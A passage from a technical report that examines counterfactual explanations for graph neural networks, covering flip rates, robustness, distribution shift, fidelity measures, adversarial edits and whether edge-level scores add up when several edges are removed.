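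With two classes, the average drop does imply a minimum share of flips. A prediction that stays the same can fall at most from 1 to 0.5, a drop of 0.5, while one that flips can drop by up to 1. If a share s of the predictions flips, the average drop F is at most s + 0.5(1 − s), and so

s ≥ 2F − 1.

In Bajaj and colleagues' plots, the fidelity axis runs up to 0.7 for Mutagenicity and up to 0.5 for BA-2motifs and NCI1. An average drop of 0.7 would mean that at least 40% of the predictions flipped. An average drop of 0.5 could occur whether none of the predictions flipped or all of them did.

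Kosan and colleagues later supplied the missing counts by running RCExplainer on three-layer GCNs for six datasets and recording the share of test graphs that kept their predicted class after the deletion. The flip rates below are one minus those shares.

| Dataset | Graphs | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Mutag | 188 molecules, mutagenic or not | 60% |
| Mutagenicity | 4,337 molecules, mutagenic or not | 60% |
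| IMDB-B | actors' collaboration networks, by film genre | 28% |
| ogbg-molhiv | molecules, by inhibition of HIV | 10% |
| AIDS | molecules, by activity against HIV | 9% |
| Proteins | enzymes and non-enzymes | 4% |

The explanations averaged only 1.0 to 1.1 edges, far fewer than the largest deletions in the original plots, so the two sets of results do not conflict. Kosan and colleagues rated RCExplainer the best counterfactual method on most of these datasets, but it left more than 70% of predictions unchanged on four of the six. Training on the remainder evidently does not ensure that its predicted class changes.

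These counts make it plausible that methods that ignore the remainder usually produce explanations that fail to flip predictions, although the counts do not measure those methods. They also suggest that non-convexity is a poor diagnosis. The claim that "GNNs are highly non-convex" applies to all six GCNs, which have the same kind of architecture, yet their flip rates range from 4% to 60%. The difference must come from the data, what each model learned from it, or how RCExplainer trained on it.

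A counterfactual method's flip rate can depend heavily on the classifier. In *Faithful, Sufficient and Understandable* (2026), changing only the classifier on Mutagenicity lowered the flip rate of one such method, C2Explainer, from 0.984 to 0.688. The 60% for RCExplainer should therefore not be taken as a fixed property of that method.

### Robustness is a separate claim

Bajaj and colleagues also complain that slight noise in a graph can change its explanation considerably. They trace this to a different cause: many methods fit each explanation to a single graph and so fit its noise as well. Either complaint could be right without the other, because the one about counterfactuals concerns how the prediction responds when someone deletes the explanation.

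To test robustness, they added noise to node features and randomly added or deleted edges without changing the predicted class. The noise affected up to 30% of nodes and edges. They then explained the noisy graph and again used AUC to measure how well the new edge weights recovered the top eight edges of the original explanation. RCExplainer scored highest on all three datasets, with PGExplainer close behind on Mutagenicity, where many molecules share structures such as carbon rings. GNNExplainer did worst on most datasets. Its AUC was well below 1 even without noise, because separate runs gave different explanations of the same prediction.

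A stable explanation can still be useless as a counterfactual. For example, a rule that always returns the edges nearest to a fixed node would give the same answer however noisy the features are, but deleting those edges might not change the network's prediction.

The benchmark by Kosan and colleagues contains a less artificial case. They trained RCExplainer from three random seeds and compared the ten-edge explanations by Jaccard similarity, the number of edges two explanations share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. The similarity between runs was higher on Proteins (0.85 to 0.91) than on Mutagenicity (0.71 to 0.75), but the flip rate was lower on Proteins (4%, compared with 60%). The comparison is only suggestive, because they measured stability with RCExplainer set to look for sufficient subgraphs and flips with it set to look for counterfactuals.

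On Mutagenicity, GNNExplainer's explanations had a similarity of only 0.46 to 0.47 between runs, but their sufficiency, a measure of quality, hardly varied. Kosan and colleagues infer that one prediction can have several explanations of similar quality. Non-convexity here means that the explainer's loss has several good minima, and the random seed plausibly determines which one the explainer reaches.

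Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2024) define a "robust counterfactual witness" as a part of the graph that is both a factual and a counterfactual explanation, and that remains both after any combination of up to k edge additions and removals. Under this definition, removing the witness must still flip the prediction after the graph is perturbed, whereas the test by Bajaj and colleagues checks only whether the explainer selects the same edges again. Verifying or generating a witness is tractable in some versions of the problem but co-NP-hard in the hardest ones.

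## The view that a changed prediction is not enough

A third group of researchers rejects an assumption the first two views share, that a changed prediction proves an explanation is counterfactual. Deleting edges takes information away from the GNN, but it also produces a graph that may be unlike any in the training data, and either effect could change the prediction. Chen, He and colleagues (2026) write in *Generating In-Distribution Counterfactual Explanation for Graph Neural Networks* that this leaves it unclear whether an explainer has found something relevant to the counterfactual or has merely benefited from the shift away from the training data.

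### Unfamiliar graphs

The difference between edited graphs and training graphs is called distribution shift. *Towards Robust Fidelity for Evaluating Explainability of Graph Neural Networks* (Zheng, Shirani et al., 2023) illustrates it with the NO2 group in mutagenic molecules. The group has only two edges, so a graph of the group alone is far smaller than a whole molecule. Deleting the group leaves a graph that looks more normal but may represent an impossible molecule. *Deconfounding to Explanation Evaluation in Graph Neural Networks* (Wu, Wang et al., 2022) notes that removing bonds or atoms can break the valency rules, which fix how many bonds each atom forms, and that such molecules never appear in the training data.

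An invented classifier shows how a shift can cause a flip. Suppose that every training and test graph has exactly 25 edges, and that the classifier computes

logit for "house" = 3 + 0.4 × (number of edges − 25)

if the graph contains a house, with −3 in place of 3 if it does not. It predicts "house" when the logit is above zero. The second term is zero on all the available data, so the classifier is always right and no accuracy test reveals the term. Now delete eight edges that lie outside the house. The logit falls to 3 − 3.2 = −0.2 and the prediction flips, although the house is intact. The set is even minimal, since restoring any one edge brings the logit back to 0.2. But any other eight edges outside the house would have done the same, so it would be wrong to present these eight as the reason for the prediction.

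In their theoretical analysis, Zheng and colleagues assume that a classifier becomes less reliable as graphs become less typical. If d is the number of edges by which a graph differs from the nearest typical graph, the classifier agrees with the best possible classifier with probability

(1 / (d + 1))^δ,

where δ measures how fragile it is. With δ = 0.5, the probability is 1 for a typical graph, 0.5 at a distance of three edges and 0.33 at a distance of eight. This is an assumption about GNNs, and how well it fits a given model is an empirical matter.

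Wu and colleagues give a real example, although they kept a subgraph instead of deleting one. A GNN had classified a graph as "House" because of the motif attached to it. The GNN assigned "House" a probability of 0.21 when given only the motif, but 0.70 when given another subgraph with less of the relevant information.

One objection is that these outputs still describe the model accurately. The invented classifier changes its prediction when eight edges are removed, and a user whose data sometimes lacks edges would want to know that. Zheng and colleagues would call the new prediction unreliable because they compare it with the true distribution of labels for the edited graph. They are asking whether the deleted edges carry information about the label, whereas a counterfactual explanation of a GNN concerns what the GNN would have predicted, rightly or wrongly. The two questions have the same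 answer only if the model is still accurate on the edited graph.

### Retraining on edited graphs

Amara, El-Assady and Ying (2023), in *GInX-Eval*, used retraining to try to separate lost information from distribution shift. An explanation method ranks the edges of every graph, and the procedure deletes the top 10% from each training and test graph. It then continues to train the GNN on the edited training graphs and measures its accuracy on the edited test graphs. The procedure repeats these steps for 20%, 30% and so on, up to 90%. Because the GNN has been trained on edited graphs, a fall in accuracy should reflect missing information.

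Their check of the procedure is also good evidence that distribution shift affects deletion tests. They used synthetic graphs that contain either a house or a grid motif, and deleted edges in three orders: motif edges first, motif edges last, and random. Without further training, accuracy fell in all three cases. With further training, deleting the uninformative edges first did no harm, while accuracy dropped sharply after 10% of the edges were deleted in the motif-first order and began to fall after 20% in the random order. The earlier losses from deleting uninformative edges therefore occurred because the edited graphs differed from those the GNN was trained on.

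Amara and colleagues tested explanation methods with GIN and GAT models on four real-world datasets and with GIN on two synthetic ones. They report that random deletion removed more informative edges than five of the methods, including PGExplainer, RCExplainer and occlusion. However, on every dataset except Benzene, random deletion also had about as much effect as deleting the ground-truth explanation, so the measure could hardly show that any method beats chance. Elsewhere, the paper describes PGExplainer and RCExplainer as performing well on the same score.

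Occlusion ranks edges by the measured effect of removing them, so its top edge has the largest effect of any single edge on the original model. It does poorly after retraining, when the GNN can learn to rely on other edges that carry the same information. On MUTAG, a retrained GNN still reached 85% accuracy with a random half of the edges removed. GInX-Eval thus measures a property of the data, namely whether a GNN could learn the task without certain edges. In the invented classifier, retraining on graphs with missing edges would shrink the 0.4 towards zero and remove the flip, but it would also produce a different model from the one being explained.

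Retraining can also let a GNN infer the class from the pattern of deletions. Suppose an explainer deletes a bond at one end of every mutagenic molecule and at the other end of every non-mutagenic one. A retrained GNN could read the class from the position of the gap, and its accuracy would stay high regardless of how much information the deleted bonds had carried. In *F-Fidelity*, Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024) raise this objection to ROAR ("remove and retrain"), the method for image classifiers on which GInX-Eval builds.

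### Deleting a random part of the explanation

The 2023 paper by Zheng and colleagues makes the edit smaller rather than changing the model, because the GNN to be explained is usually a black box that the evaluator cannot retrain. Their measure, Robust Fidelity, deletes each edge of the explanation with a probability of 0.1, runs the GNN, and averages the drop in the class score over 50 random draws. A probability of 1 would delete every edge of the explanation and give ordinary deletion fidelity.

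To test the measure, they damaged planted motifs by controlled amounts, dropping some motif edges and adding unrelated ones. They then computed the rank correlation between each measure and the number of edges that differed between the damaged explanation and the motif. A good measure should fall as the damage grows, so the ideal correlation is −1.

| Model and dataset | Deletion fidelity | Robust version |
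|---|---|---|
| GCN, Tree-Cycles | 0.229 | −0.990 |
| GCN, Tree-Grid | 0.095 | −1.000 |
| GCN, BA-2motifs | −0.924 | −1.000 |
| GCN, MUTAG | −0.190 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Cycles | 0.200 | −1.000 |
| GIN, Tree-Grid | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GIN, BA-2motifs | −0.838 | −1.000 |
| GIN, MUTAG | −1.000 | −1.000 |

The robust version ranks the explanations nearly perfectly in seven of the eight cases. In the eighth, both measures rank them in exactly the wrong order, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to GIN generalising poorly on that dataset. But the correct ranking in this test is based on closeness to the motif, and a GNN may use only part of the motif.

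Robust Fidelity also does not test the counterfactual. For the two-edge NO2 group, a draw deletes nothing 81% of the time and both edges 1% of the time. For a six-edge house, a draw deletes nothing 53% of the time and the whole house once in a million draws. The measure therefore mostly reflects the loss of one or two edges. It does not show whether the prediction would change if the whole explanation were removed, unless the effects of single edges add up.

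F-Fidelity trains a copy of the model further on inputs with random parts missing, up to a fixed share of each input, and never deletes more than that share during evaluation. With a limit of 10%, for example, a test on a graph of 100 edges deletes at most ten, even if the explanation has 40. Because the gaps in training are random, they cannot reveal the class, as the gaps in ROAR can.

The main experiments cover images, time series and text, so they bear only indirectly on GNNs. Zheng and colleagues added increasing amounts of noise to good explanations and checked whether each measure recovered the known order of quality. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images, with explanations from a method called Grad-CAM, the correlation should again have been −1. It was −0.60 for F-Fidelity, 0.20 for Robust Fidelity, 0.81 for plain deletion fidelity and 0.99 for ROAR. ROAR, which retrains the model on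 the explainer's own deletions, therefore did worst. In sentiment classification, plain deletion fidelity already ranked the explanations perfectly, because the text models were robust to missing words. Zheng and colleagues recommend first measuring how accuracy changes as random parts of the input are removed, and using the simple measure if accuracy stays stable. The same check takes little compute for a GNN.

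### Filling in the missing part

Wu and colleagues treat distribution shift as a confounder, meaning a common cause that makes two things appear related. In their causal diagram, the shift influences both which subgraph the evaluator tests and what the GNN predicts. They cannot measure the shift, so they use a technique called front-door adjustment, which runs the causal effect through an intermediate variable. Here this variable is a completed graph G*, which contains the subgraph S and resembles the training data. The effect of the subgraph on the prediction Y is then

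P(Y | do(S)) = Σ over G* of P(G* | S) · Σ over S′ of P(Y | G*, S′) · P(S′),

where do(S) means setting the subgraph to S by intervention, and S′ runs over the possible subgraphs. In practice, a generative model proposes several completions of the subgraph, and the GNN predicts a class for each. The average shows how strongly the subgraph supports a class when it sits in plausible surroundings.

The causal diagram is questionable for a trained GNN. The GNN receives only the subgraph, which determines its output, so the shift is a property of the subgraph and cannot affect the prediction separately. The average over completions is still informative, but it measures something different and depends on the generative model as well as the GNN. Applying the idea to deletion adds to the difficulty, because a generator that fills the gap left by an NO2 group may put the group back or add another group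 that the GNN associates with mutagenicity.

More recent work differs on whether to keep the model fixed. *Quantifying Explanation Quality in Graph Neural Networks using Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) uses explanations to guide the training of GNNs and grades the explanations by how well those GNNs perform on unfamiliar graphs. This is even further from studying the behaviour of one fixed model. Chen and colleagues keep the model fixed and try to find edits that stay close to the original data.

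### Explanations and attacks

Even if an edit is tiny and the edited graph looks normal, the edit might flip the prediction by exploiting a weakness in the model and reveal nothing about why the model normally predicts the class. This could happen because the search for a counterfactual explanation, like the search for an adversarial example, looks for a small change that flips the prediction. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a model misclassify it, such as a picture of a turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle.

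Mohammadi, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Quantitative Assessment of GNN Counterfactual Explanation Robustness and Reproducibility under Adversarial Influence*, reran five counterfactual explainers and two established attacks to compare the two kinds of method. For node classification on BA-Shapes, they restricted the attack Nettack to deleting edges within three steps of the target node, so that it had the same task as the explainers. With few deletions, Nettack flipped more predictions than CF², an explainer that can balance sufficiency against flipping. For graph classification on Mutagenicity, however, GCFExplainer, which looks for a small set of counterfactual graphs that serves many molecules, did better than Meta Attack. Its counterfactuals were close to more of the input molecules and required smaller changes.

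Nettack's success shows that a high flip rate and a small edit are not enough to identify an explanation, since a method that is not meant to explain anything can achieve both. It does not show that the explainers' edits are adversarial. Mohammadi and colleagues cite a distinction that could help, which is that an adversarial example must be misclassified but a counterfactual need not be. A flip to "non-mutagenic" is an error only if the edited molecule is still mutagenic, and one cannot determine that from the model alone. With planted motifs, one can at least check whether the edit broke the motif.

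Another possible test is to apply the edit to a second GNN trained on the same data. A flip that depends on a quirk of one model should often fail on the other. In reruns by Mohammadi and colleagues, the flip rate of CF² varied from 0.58 to 0.90 with the classifier's performance and the preparation of the data, which gives some reason to expect differences between models. Again, though, someone looking for weaknesses in a particular GNN would want to find the quirk. If an attacker can fool a fraud detector by deleting one edge, the detector has a serious weakness, even if the edge reveals nothing about fraud.

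Chen and colleagues built ICExplainer to generate graphs that resemble the original but get a different predicted class. It randomly adds and removes edges, then trains a denoising network to reconstruct such a graph, guided by a compressed description of the input graph. The final edits can add edges as well as delete them. To make counterfactuals from methods that select sufficient subgraphs, such as GNNExplainer, Chen and colleagues deleted the highest-ranked edges.

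They measured drift with the maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They computed it for the graphs' degrees, for their clustering (how often a node's neighbours are connected to each other) and for their spectra (the eigenvalues of a matrix that represents the graph), and added up the three values. These are the averages for MUTAG:

| Method | Predictions flipped | Share of graph changed | Drift |
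|---|---|---|---|
| GNNExplainer | 17% | 21% | 0.30 |
| PGExplainer | 32% | 21% | 1.08 |
| ProxyExplainer | 37% | 9% | 0.17 |
| D4Explainer | 68% | 10% | 0.23 |
| CF² | 76% | 46% | 0.28 |
| ICExplainer | 84% | 5% | 0.16 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that drift is a serious problem for the older methods. But their results also count against the strongest version of this view. If flips came mainly from strange graphs, the methods that drift most should flip the most predictions. PGExplainer drifts by far the most but flips only a third of predictions. ICExplainer drifts the least and flips the most, as it also does on Tree-Cycles, Tree-Grid and BA-2motifs. So drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high flip rate, although it may still explain individual flips.

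Low drift does not rule out an adversarial edit either. Deleting one well-chosen bond barely changes the degrees, the clustering or the spectrum, so an attack would pass this test easily. The three statistics also do not measure valency, even though Chen and colleagues give impossible molecules as a reason to avoid drift.

### High scores without an explanation

The remaining objection concerns faithfulness scores, which rate an explanation by editing the input and rerunning the model. *What Does It Mean to Remove an Edge?* (Di Mauro, Grassia and Mangioni, 2026) summarises two results about them by Azzolin and co-authors. *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable and Domain Invariant GNNs* (2025) shows that different faithfulness measures are not interchangeable. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to Find Them* (2026) constructs explanations that score well without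 explaining the model.

The coloured toy graph illustrates the 2025 result. A red edge scores best on sufficiency and the green edge scores best on removal effect, so a method can do well on one measure and poorly on the other even when both are measured correctly.

Useless explanations can also score well in ordinary benchmarks. The simplest is the whole input graph, since keeping it leaves the prediction unchanged and deleting it removes all the input. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that Robust Fidelity does not solve this problem. Agarwal, Zitnik and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Probing GNN Explainers*, found that random edges matched and sometimes beat established explanation methods on faithfulness across nine real-world datasets. In the experiments by Amara and colleagues, random rankings had the best faithfulness on BA-2motifs, and a ranking that deliberately reversed the ground truth scored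 best on a set of handwritten digits converted to graphs. The Agarwal and Amara studies both measured how well the prediction is preserved when the explanation is kept, so they do not show that random edges would do equally well in a deletion test.

A subtler failure can occur in a self-explainable GNN, which produces an explanation together with its prediction. Suppose one part of the model reads the whole molecule and selects a subgraph, and another part predicts the class from that subgraph alone. The selector could classify the molecule itself and encode the result in an arbitrary choice, such as a carbon–carbon bond for "mutagenic" and a carbon–hydrogen bond for "non-mutagenic". The selected bond would be sufficient for the second part to predict the class, and swapping it for the other kind would flip the prediction, even though the bond had nothing to do with why the selector classified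 the molecule as mutagenic.

A deletion test on the complete model can expose this trick. If someone deletes the selected bond from the original molecule and runs both parts again, the selector can select another carbon–carbon bond, and the prediction stays the same. The failure is therefore a problem for scores that test only part of the computation, but not for the definition of a deletion counterfactual. This trick cannot make the complete model's prediction flip on the edited input, although a flip may still have any of the causes described above.

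### Which purposes need a realistic edit

Realism matters least in debugging, where the aim is to learn how the model behaves, including how it fails on strange graphs. Those failures are especially relevant if missing data or an attacker could produce such graphs in use. The developer still has to check whether the flip depends on the particular edges removed. A simple control is to delete the same number of edges at random, rerun the unchanged model, and repeat this several times. In the invented classifier, deleting any eight edges outside the house flips the prediction, which points to the real fault, the model's dependence on the number of edges. If the selected deletion flips the prediction but random ones rarely do, general damage to the graph is a poor explanation for the flip.

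Advice to a person, as in the credit example, requires an edit that the person can make. The advice can work even if the edited graph looks unusual, because the bank's model will approve the application if its prediction flips on that graph. But if the flip depends on a weakness in the model, the advice may stop working as soon as the bank retrains it.

Explanations have to meet the strictest requirements when they are used for scientific insight. A chemist who wants to know whether an NO2 group causes mutations needs to compare two molecules that can exist, and the GNN has to be right about both. The natural comparison replaces the group with a hydrogen atom, which deletion alone cannot do if the graph lists hydrogens explicitly. Retraining is reasonable here because the chemist cares about the information in the molecules rather than one particular set of trained weights.

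## From the influence of single edges to the removal of a set

An explanation usually contains several edges, but gradients, removal effects and edge masks give each edge its own score. Treating the top-scoring edges as a deletion counterfactual therefore relies on an assumption about how their effects combine. The simplest is that the model is additive, meaning that removing a set of edges lowers the class score by the sum of the drops from removing each edge alone.

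*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) has a convenient measure of departures from additivity. It deals with connections inside neural networks instead of edges in an input graph, but the definition carries over:

interaction of two edges = joint effect − (effect of the first + effect of the second).

If the interaction is zero, the effect of removing both edges is the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. Otherwise, the effect of removing one edge depends on whether the other is still there.

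### Bounds from the gradient

Each edge has a weight between 0 and 1, where 1 leaves the edge as it is and 0 blocks its messages. The class score is a function f of all the weights. In a GIN layer, a weight of 0 has the same effect as deleting the edge. Di Mauro and colleagues show that this is not true of GCN or GAT layers. The derivation below assumes that a weight of 0 is equivalent to deleting the edge.

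Let gᵢ be the gradient for edge i at the intact graph, where every weight is 1. If f is linear, removing a set S lowers the score by exactly the sum of the gradients:

f(intact) − f(S removed) = sum of gᵢ over the edges in S.

If f is not linear, the same sum gives the drop along the tangent at the intact graph. A concave function never rises above its tangent, and a convex function never falls below it. Therefore:

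- if f is concave, the drop is at least the sum of the gradients;
- if f is convex, the drop is at most the sum of the gradients.

Suppose that f is a logit, that the GNN predicts the class whenever f is above 0, and that f is 3 on the intact graph. Three edges have gradients of 1.5, 1 and 1, which sum to 3.5. Removing all three must flip the prediction if f is concave. If f is convex, the removal lowers f by at most 3.5, so the prediction may not flip. Convexity only guarantees that some removals cannot flip the prediction, such as removing edges whose gradients sum to 2.

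This counts against the claim that non-convexity separates influence from counterfactuals, because a curved concave function is non-convex, and concavity is the property that lets large gradients guarantee a flip.

Real GNNs rarely meet the conditions for either bound. With a single sum layer followed by ReLU units and a linear output, the score is convex in the edge weights if no output weight is negative, and concave if none is positive. Trained networks normally have output weights of both signs.

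### A convex score that fails and a non-convex score that works

Two neighbours send different signals to a node over edges with weights w₁ and w₂, and the GNN predicts "yes" when the class score is above 0.5. Compare two possible scores, each of which needs only one ReLU unit:

max(w₁, w₂) = w₂ + ReLU(w₁ − w₂)

min(w₁, w₂) = w₁ − ReLU(w₁ − w₂)

Both equal 1 on the intact graph. The maximum is convex, because the larger of two linear functions always is. Removing either edge leaves it at 1, so the prediction stays "yes", even though each edge is sufficient by itself. The minimum is not convex. It is 0 at the weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) but 0.5 halfway between them, which is above the average of the two ends. Removing either edge takes it to 0 and flips the prediction. So non-convexity is neither necessary nor sufficient for a removal to fail. (Both functions have a kink at the intact graph,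 where several tangents fit. The bounds hold for each of them.)

Convexity cannot decide the matter because it concerns fractional weights, whereas a deletion only ever uses 0 and 1. The same deletion results are compatible with functions of every shape:

| Score with both edges, one edge, neither | Convex version | Linear in each weight | Concave version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 (either edge is enough) | max(w₁, w₂) | w₁ + w₂ − w₁w₂ | min(w₁ + w₂, 1) |
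| 1, 0, 0 (both edges are needed) | max(w₁ + w₂ − 1, 0) | w₁w₂ | min(w₁, w₂) |

The three functions in each row agree on every deletion, so no deletion experiment could distinguish them. More generally, for any number of edges, both a convex and a concave function can fit any set of deletion results.

*TN-SHAP-G* (Heidari and Rabusseau, 2026) calls the quantity in the middle column the multilinear extension. It is the average class score over random subgraphs in which each edge's weight is its probability of being present. GNNExplainer's derivation starts from the same kind of random subgraphs.

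The two rows differ in their interaction. If either edge is enough, each removal effect is 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the interaction is +1 and the single scores understate the effect of removing both. If both edges are needed, each removal effect is 1 and the joint effect is also 1, so the interaction is −1 and the sum of the single scores overstates the drop.

### Edges on the same path

Activation functions are not the only source of interactions. Even without them, as in the earlier example of a non-convex product, a signal is multiplied by the weight of every edge that it crosses. On a path from node u to j to v that carries a class score of 1, the score is

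f = w(u–j) × w(j–v).

Removing either edge lowers the output by 1, because the signal no longer arrives. Removing both also lowers it by only 1, although the individual removal effects sum to 2. The gradients are 1 each, so their sum overestimates the joint effect by the same amount.

The A–B–C row from the start of the report shows how this works in a fuller example. The nodes began with the numbers 1, 2 and 4, and two rounds of adding neighbours' numbers took A to 10. With weight a on the edge A–B and weight c on B–C, A's final number is

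f = 1 + 4a + a² + 4ac.

The term 1 is A's own number, and 4a comes from B's number, which reaches A in two ways. The term a² comes from A's number passing to B and back, and 4ac comes from C's number reaching A through B.

| Removed | Sum of gradients | Sum of removal effects | Actual drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| B–C | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| both edges | 14 | 13 | 9 |

The gradient for A–B is too high because one signal crosses that edge twice. The effects of removing each edge separately sum to 13, while removing both lowers the score by only 9, because C's contribution needs both edges and the sum counts it twice. If the GNN predicted "yes" for any score above 0, a drop of 13 would flip the prediction, but the actual score after removing both edges is 1, so the prediction would stay "yes".

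Schnake, Eberle and colleagues (2020) argue in *Higher-Order Explanations of Graph Neural Networks via Relevant Walks* that a first-order analysis misses the joint effects of edges, because the input graph enters a GNN at every layer and the layers multiply its edges together. Their method, GNN-LRP, scores walks, which are the sequences of edges that signals follow through the layers. For networks with piecewise linear functions and no constant terms, they prove that the prediction splits exactly into contributions from groups of edges, where each group has one edge per layer and edges can repeat.

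Such a decomposition suggests a better way to predict the effect of removing a set of edges, by subtracting the contribution of every walk that uses at least one of them and counting each walk only once. This is exact in a GNN without activation functions. If all walks in such a network contribute positively, removing the edges together can never lower the output by more than the sum of the drops from removing each edge alone. If some walks contribute negatively, the joint drop can exceed that sum. With ReLU units the prediction is only approximate, because deleting an edge can switch units on or off and so change the contributions of the remaining walks.

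Long paths are also a problem for integrated gradients, which averages the gradient as the edge weights rise from 0 to 1. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) warns that this method systematically underestimates information that travels over many edges. For example, if a path of five edges contributes 1 to the score, the gradient for each edge is t⁴ when all the weights equal t. Each edge therefore receives an average of 1/5, although removing any one of them would lower the score by 1.

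### When gradients are exact

The double counting disappears if each layer has its own copy of every edge weight, as He and colleagues prove for linear GNNs of any depth. The score is linear in the weights of a single layer when the weights in the other layers stay fixed. Removing one edge's copy from that layer therefore lowers the score by exactly that copy's gradient, and removing several copies from the same layer lowers it by exactly the sum of their gradients.

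In the A–B–C example, the second layer's message from B to A contributes 7, and blocking it lowers A's value from 10 to 3. In the first layer, the messages from B to A, from A to B and from C to B contribute 2, 1 and 4. Blocking all three lowers A's value by 7, which matches the sum of their contributions.

But deleting an edge from the graph removes its copies from every layer. For A–B, the copies contribute 7 + 2 + 1 = 10, which is the gradient in the table, while the true removal effect is 9. So the theorem gives exact additivity for an operation other than deleting edges. With a single layer, the two operations are the same, and He and colleagues note that removal effects, integrated gradients and several other scores then coincide.

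He and colleagues extend the result to ReLU networks by assuming that every unit is active independently and with the same probability. On average, such a network behaves like a scaled-down linear one. This is weak support for any particular explanation, since one trained network on one graph has a definite pattern of active units. They acknowledge that removing an edge may change this pattern unpredictably.

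### GNNExplainer and the sign of the gradient

Another result by He and colleagues connects gradients with learned masks. If the gradient for an edge is positive at every weight between 0 and 1, raising the weight always raises the class score, so the best value for GNNExplainer's objective is 1. If the gradient is always negative, the best value is 0. The size of the gradient makes no difference in either case, yet Ying and colleagues rejected gradient methods for graphs by arguing that gradients can be very large, but only over very small intervals.

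He and colleagues tested the connection with a baseline called Positive Gradients, which gives an edge a score of 1 if its gradient is positive and 0 otherwise. They compared masks by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two masks are proportional. In one synthetic task, a one-layer linear GNN decides whether a node has more red or more blue neighbours. The graphs have 2,000 nodes, of which 10 are red, 10 are blue and the rest are grey. On this task, GNNExplainer's masks had an average similarity of 0.998 to those from Positive Gradients.

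In the same experiment, GNNExplainer gave weights near zero both to edges that counted against the prediction and to edges that had no effect, so its masks did not distinguish between them. Running it again with the opposite class as the target identified the edges that counted against the prediction. Subtracting the second mask from the first gave a result with a similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients.

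The other synthetic task is non-linear. A four-layer GNN predicts the number of steps from a node to the nearest infected node, in random graphs with 50 infected nodes out of 1,000. The similarity between GNNExplainer and Positive Gradients fell to 0.847, which is still high. Gradients and removal effects for single layers were also very similar, despite the ReLU units.

A mask that follows only the sign of the gradient cannot rank edges by the size of their effects, and even the sign may change as the edge weights change. To measure how often this happens on real data, He et al. trained GCN, GAT and GIN models with one to five layers on five node-classification datasets and three graph-classification datasets. They then lowered the edge weights from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05 and counted the edges whose gradient changed sign. Almost all edges did in graph classification, but only a small percentage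 did in node classification, and that percentage rose slightly as the networks became more non-linear.

This matters for single removals because an edge's removal effect is the average of its gradient as its weight goes from 1 to 0 while the other edges stay intact. If the gradient's sign never changes, the gradient at the intact graph at least shows whether deleting the edge will lower or raise the class score. If the sign does change, that prediction can be wrong. For example, the score 2 − 5w + 4w² has a gradient of 3 at w = 1, which suggests that deleting the edge will lower the score, but deletion raises it from 1 to 2.

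The tasks themselves may not explain the contrast between them. The graph classifiers also used mean pooling and layer normalisation, which rescales a network's internal values, and He and colleagues did not test these choices separately. Some of the models also barely worked. The five-layer GAT scored 50% on two of the graph datasets, which is no better than guessing on the measure used.

Even stable signs would not make the effects of removing edges additive. In the path from u to j to v, both gradients are positive or zero at every weight, yet the effects of removing each edge alone add up to twice the drop from removing both. He et al. acknowledge that considering edges individually can miss such dependencies.

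### Large edits in trained networks

Sums of first-order effects can still be useful for large edits. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks*, estimate how adding or deleting edges changes a quantity such as the validation loss, the model's average error on data held back from training. They let the model adapt to the edited graph, so one part of their estimate deals with the change in the model's parameters and the other with the change in message passing while the parameters stay fixed. The second part is a sum of edge gradients.

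On a four-layer GCN for the Cora citation network, Heo and colleagues found that the correlation between predicted and actual effects reached 0.95 for single edits. It was still 0.84 for predictions of the validation loss when they inserted 100 edges at once. The predictions became less accurate as the number of edits grew, which the researchers attribute to the first-order approximation being poor when the parameters change a lot.

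These numbers are encouraging, but explanations are a harder case. Edges scattered over a large citation network seldom lie on the same short path, but the edges in a node's explanation are more likely to, because they all belong to one computation graph. The validation loss also averages over many nodes, while a flip concerns a single prediction. Finally, a high correlation doesn't show that the estimates have the right scale. Estimates that were always twice the true effect would have a correlation of 1 with it, yet relying on them would mean predicting many flips that never happen.

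The non-convexity in the title refers to a different function, the training loss as a function of the model's parameters. An earlier method that assumes this loss is strictly convex and leaves out message passing achieved correlations of only 0.09 and 0.14 on two of the measures. Convexity matters for predicting the result of retraining, but a deletion counterfactual for a fixed model involves no retraining.

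### Measuring interactions exactly

The Shapley value, which SubgraphX uses to score subgraphs, does not solve the problem when it scores single edges. In both rows of the table of two-edge scores, each edge has a Shapley value of 0.5, because the two edges share the total of 1 equally. Yet removing one edge leaves the score at 1 in the first row and lowers it to 0 in the second.

*Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2025) therefore also assigns scores to groups of nodes. For two nodes, the score is the joint contribution of adding both minus their two individual contributions. A positive score indicates synergy and a negative one redundancy. The sign is reversed for removals, because removing two nodes that work only together has a smaller effect than the sum of their separate removal effects.

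Their most detailed measure is the Möbius interaction m(A), the part of the score that a group A contributes only when all its members are present. The class score is the sum of m(A) over all groups. Removing a set S therefore loses every group with at least one member in S, and loses it once. Adding up single removal effects counts a group once for each member that it has in S. If k(A) is the number of members that A has in S, then

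sum of single effects − joint effect = sum of (k(A) − 1) × m(A) over all groups with k(A) ≥ 2.

This is the exact condition for additivity: the sum on the right must be zero. Convexity does not appear in it.

Muschalik and colleagues found large interactions in trained GNNs. In a model that detects benzene, a ring of six carbon atoms, the largest positive Möbius interaction in one molecule was among all six ring atoms. In a mutagenic molecule, the interactions within the NO2 groups contributed more than the nitrogen atoms alone. In pyridine, a ring in which nitrogen replaces one of the carbons, the nitrogen contributed nothing by itself but interacted with the neighbouring carbons.

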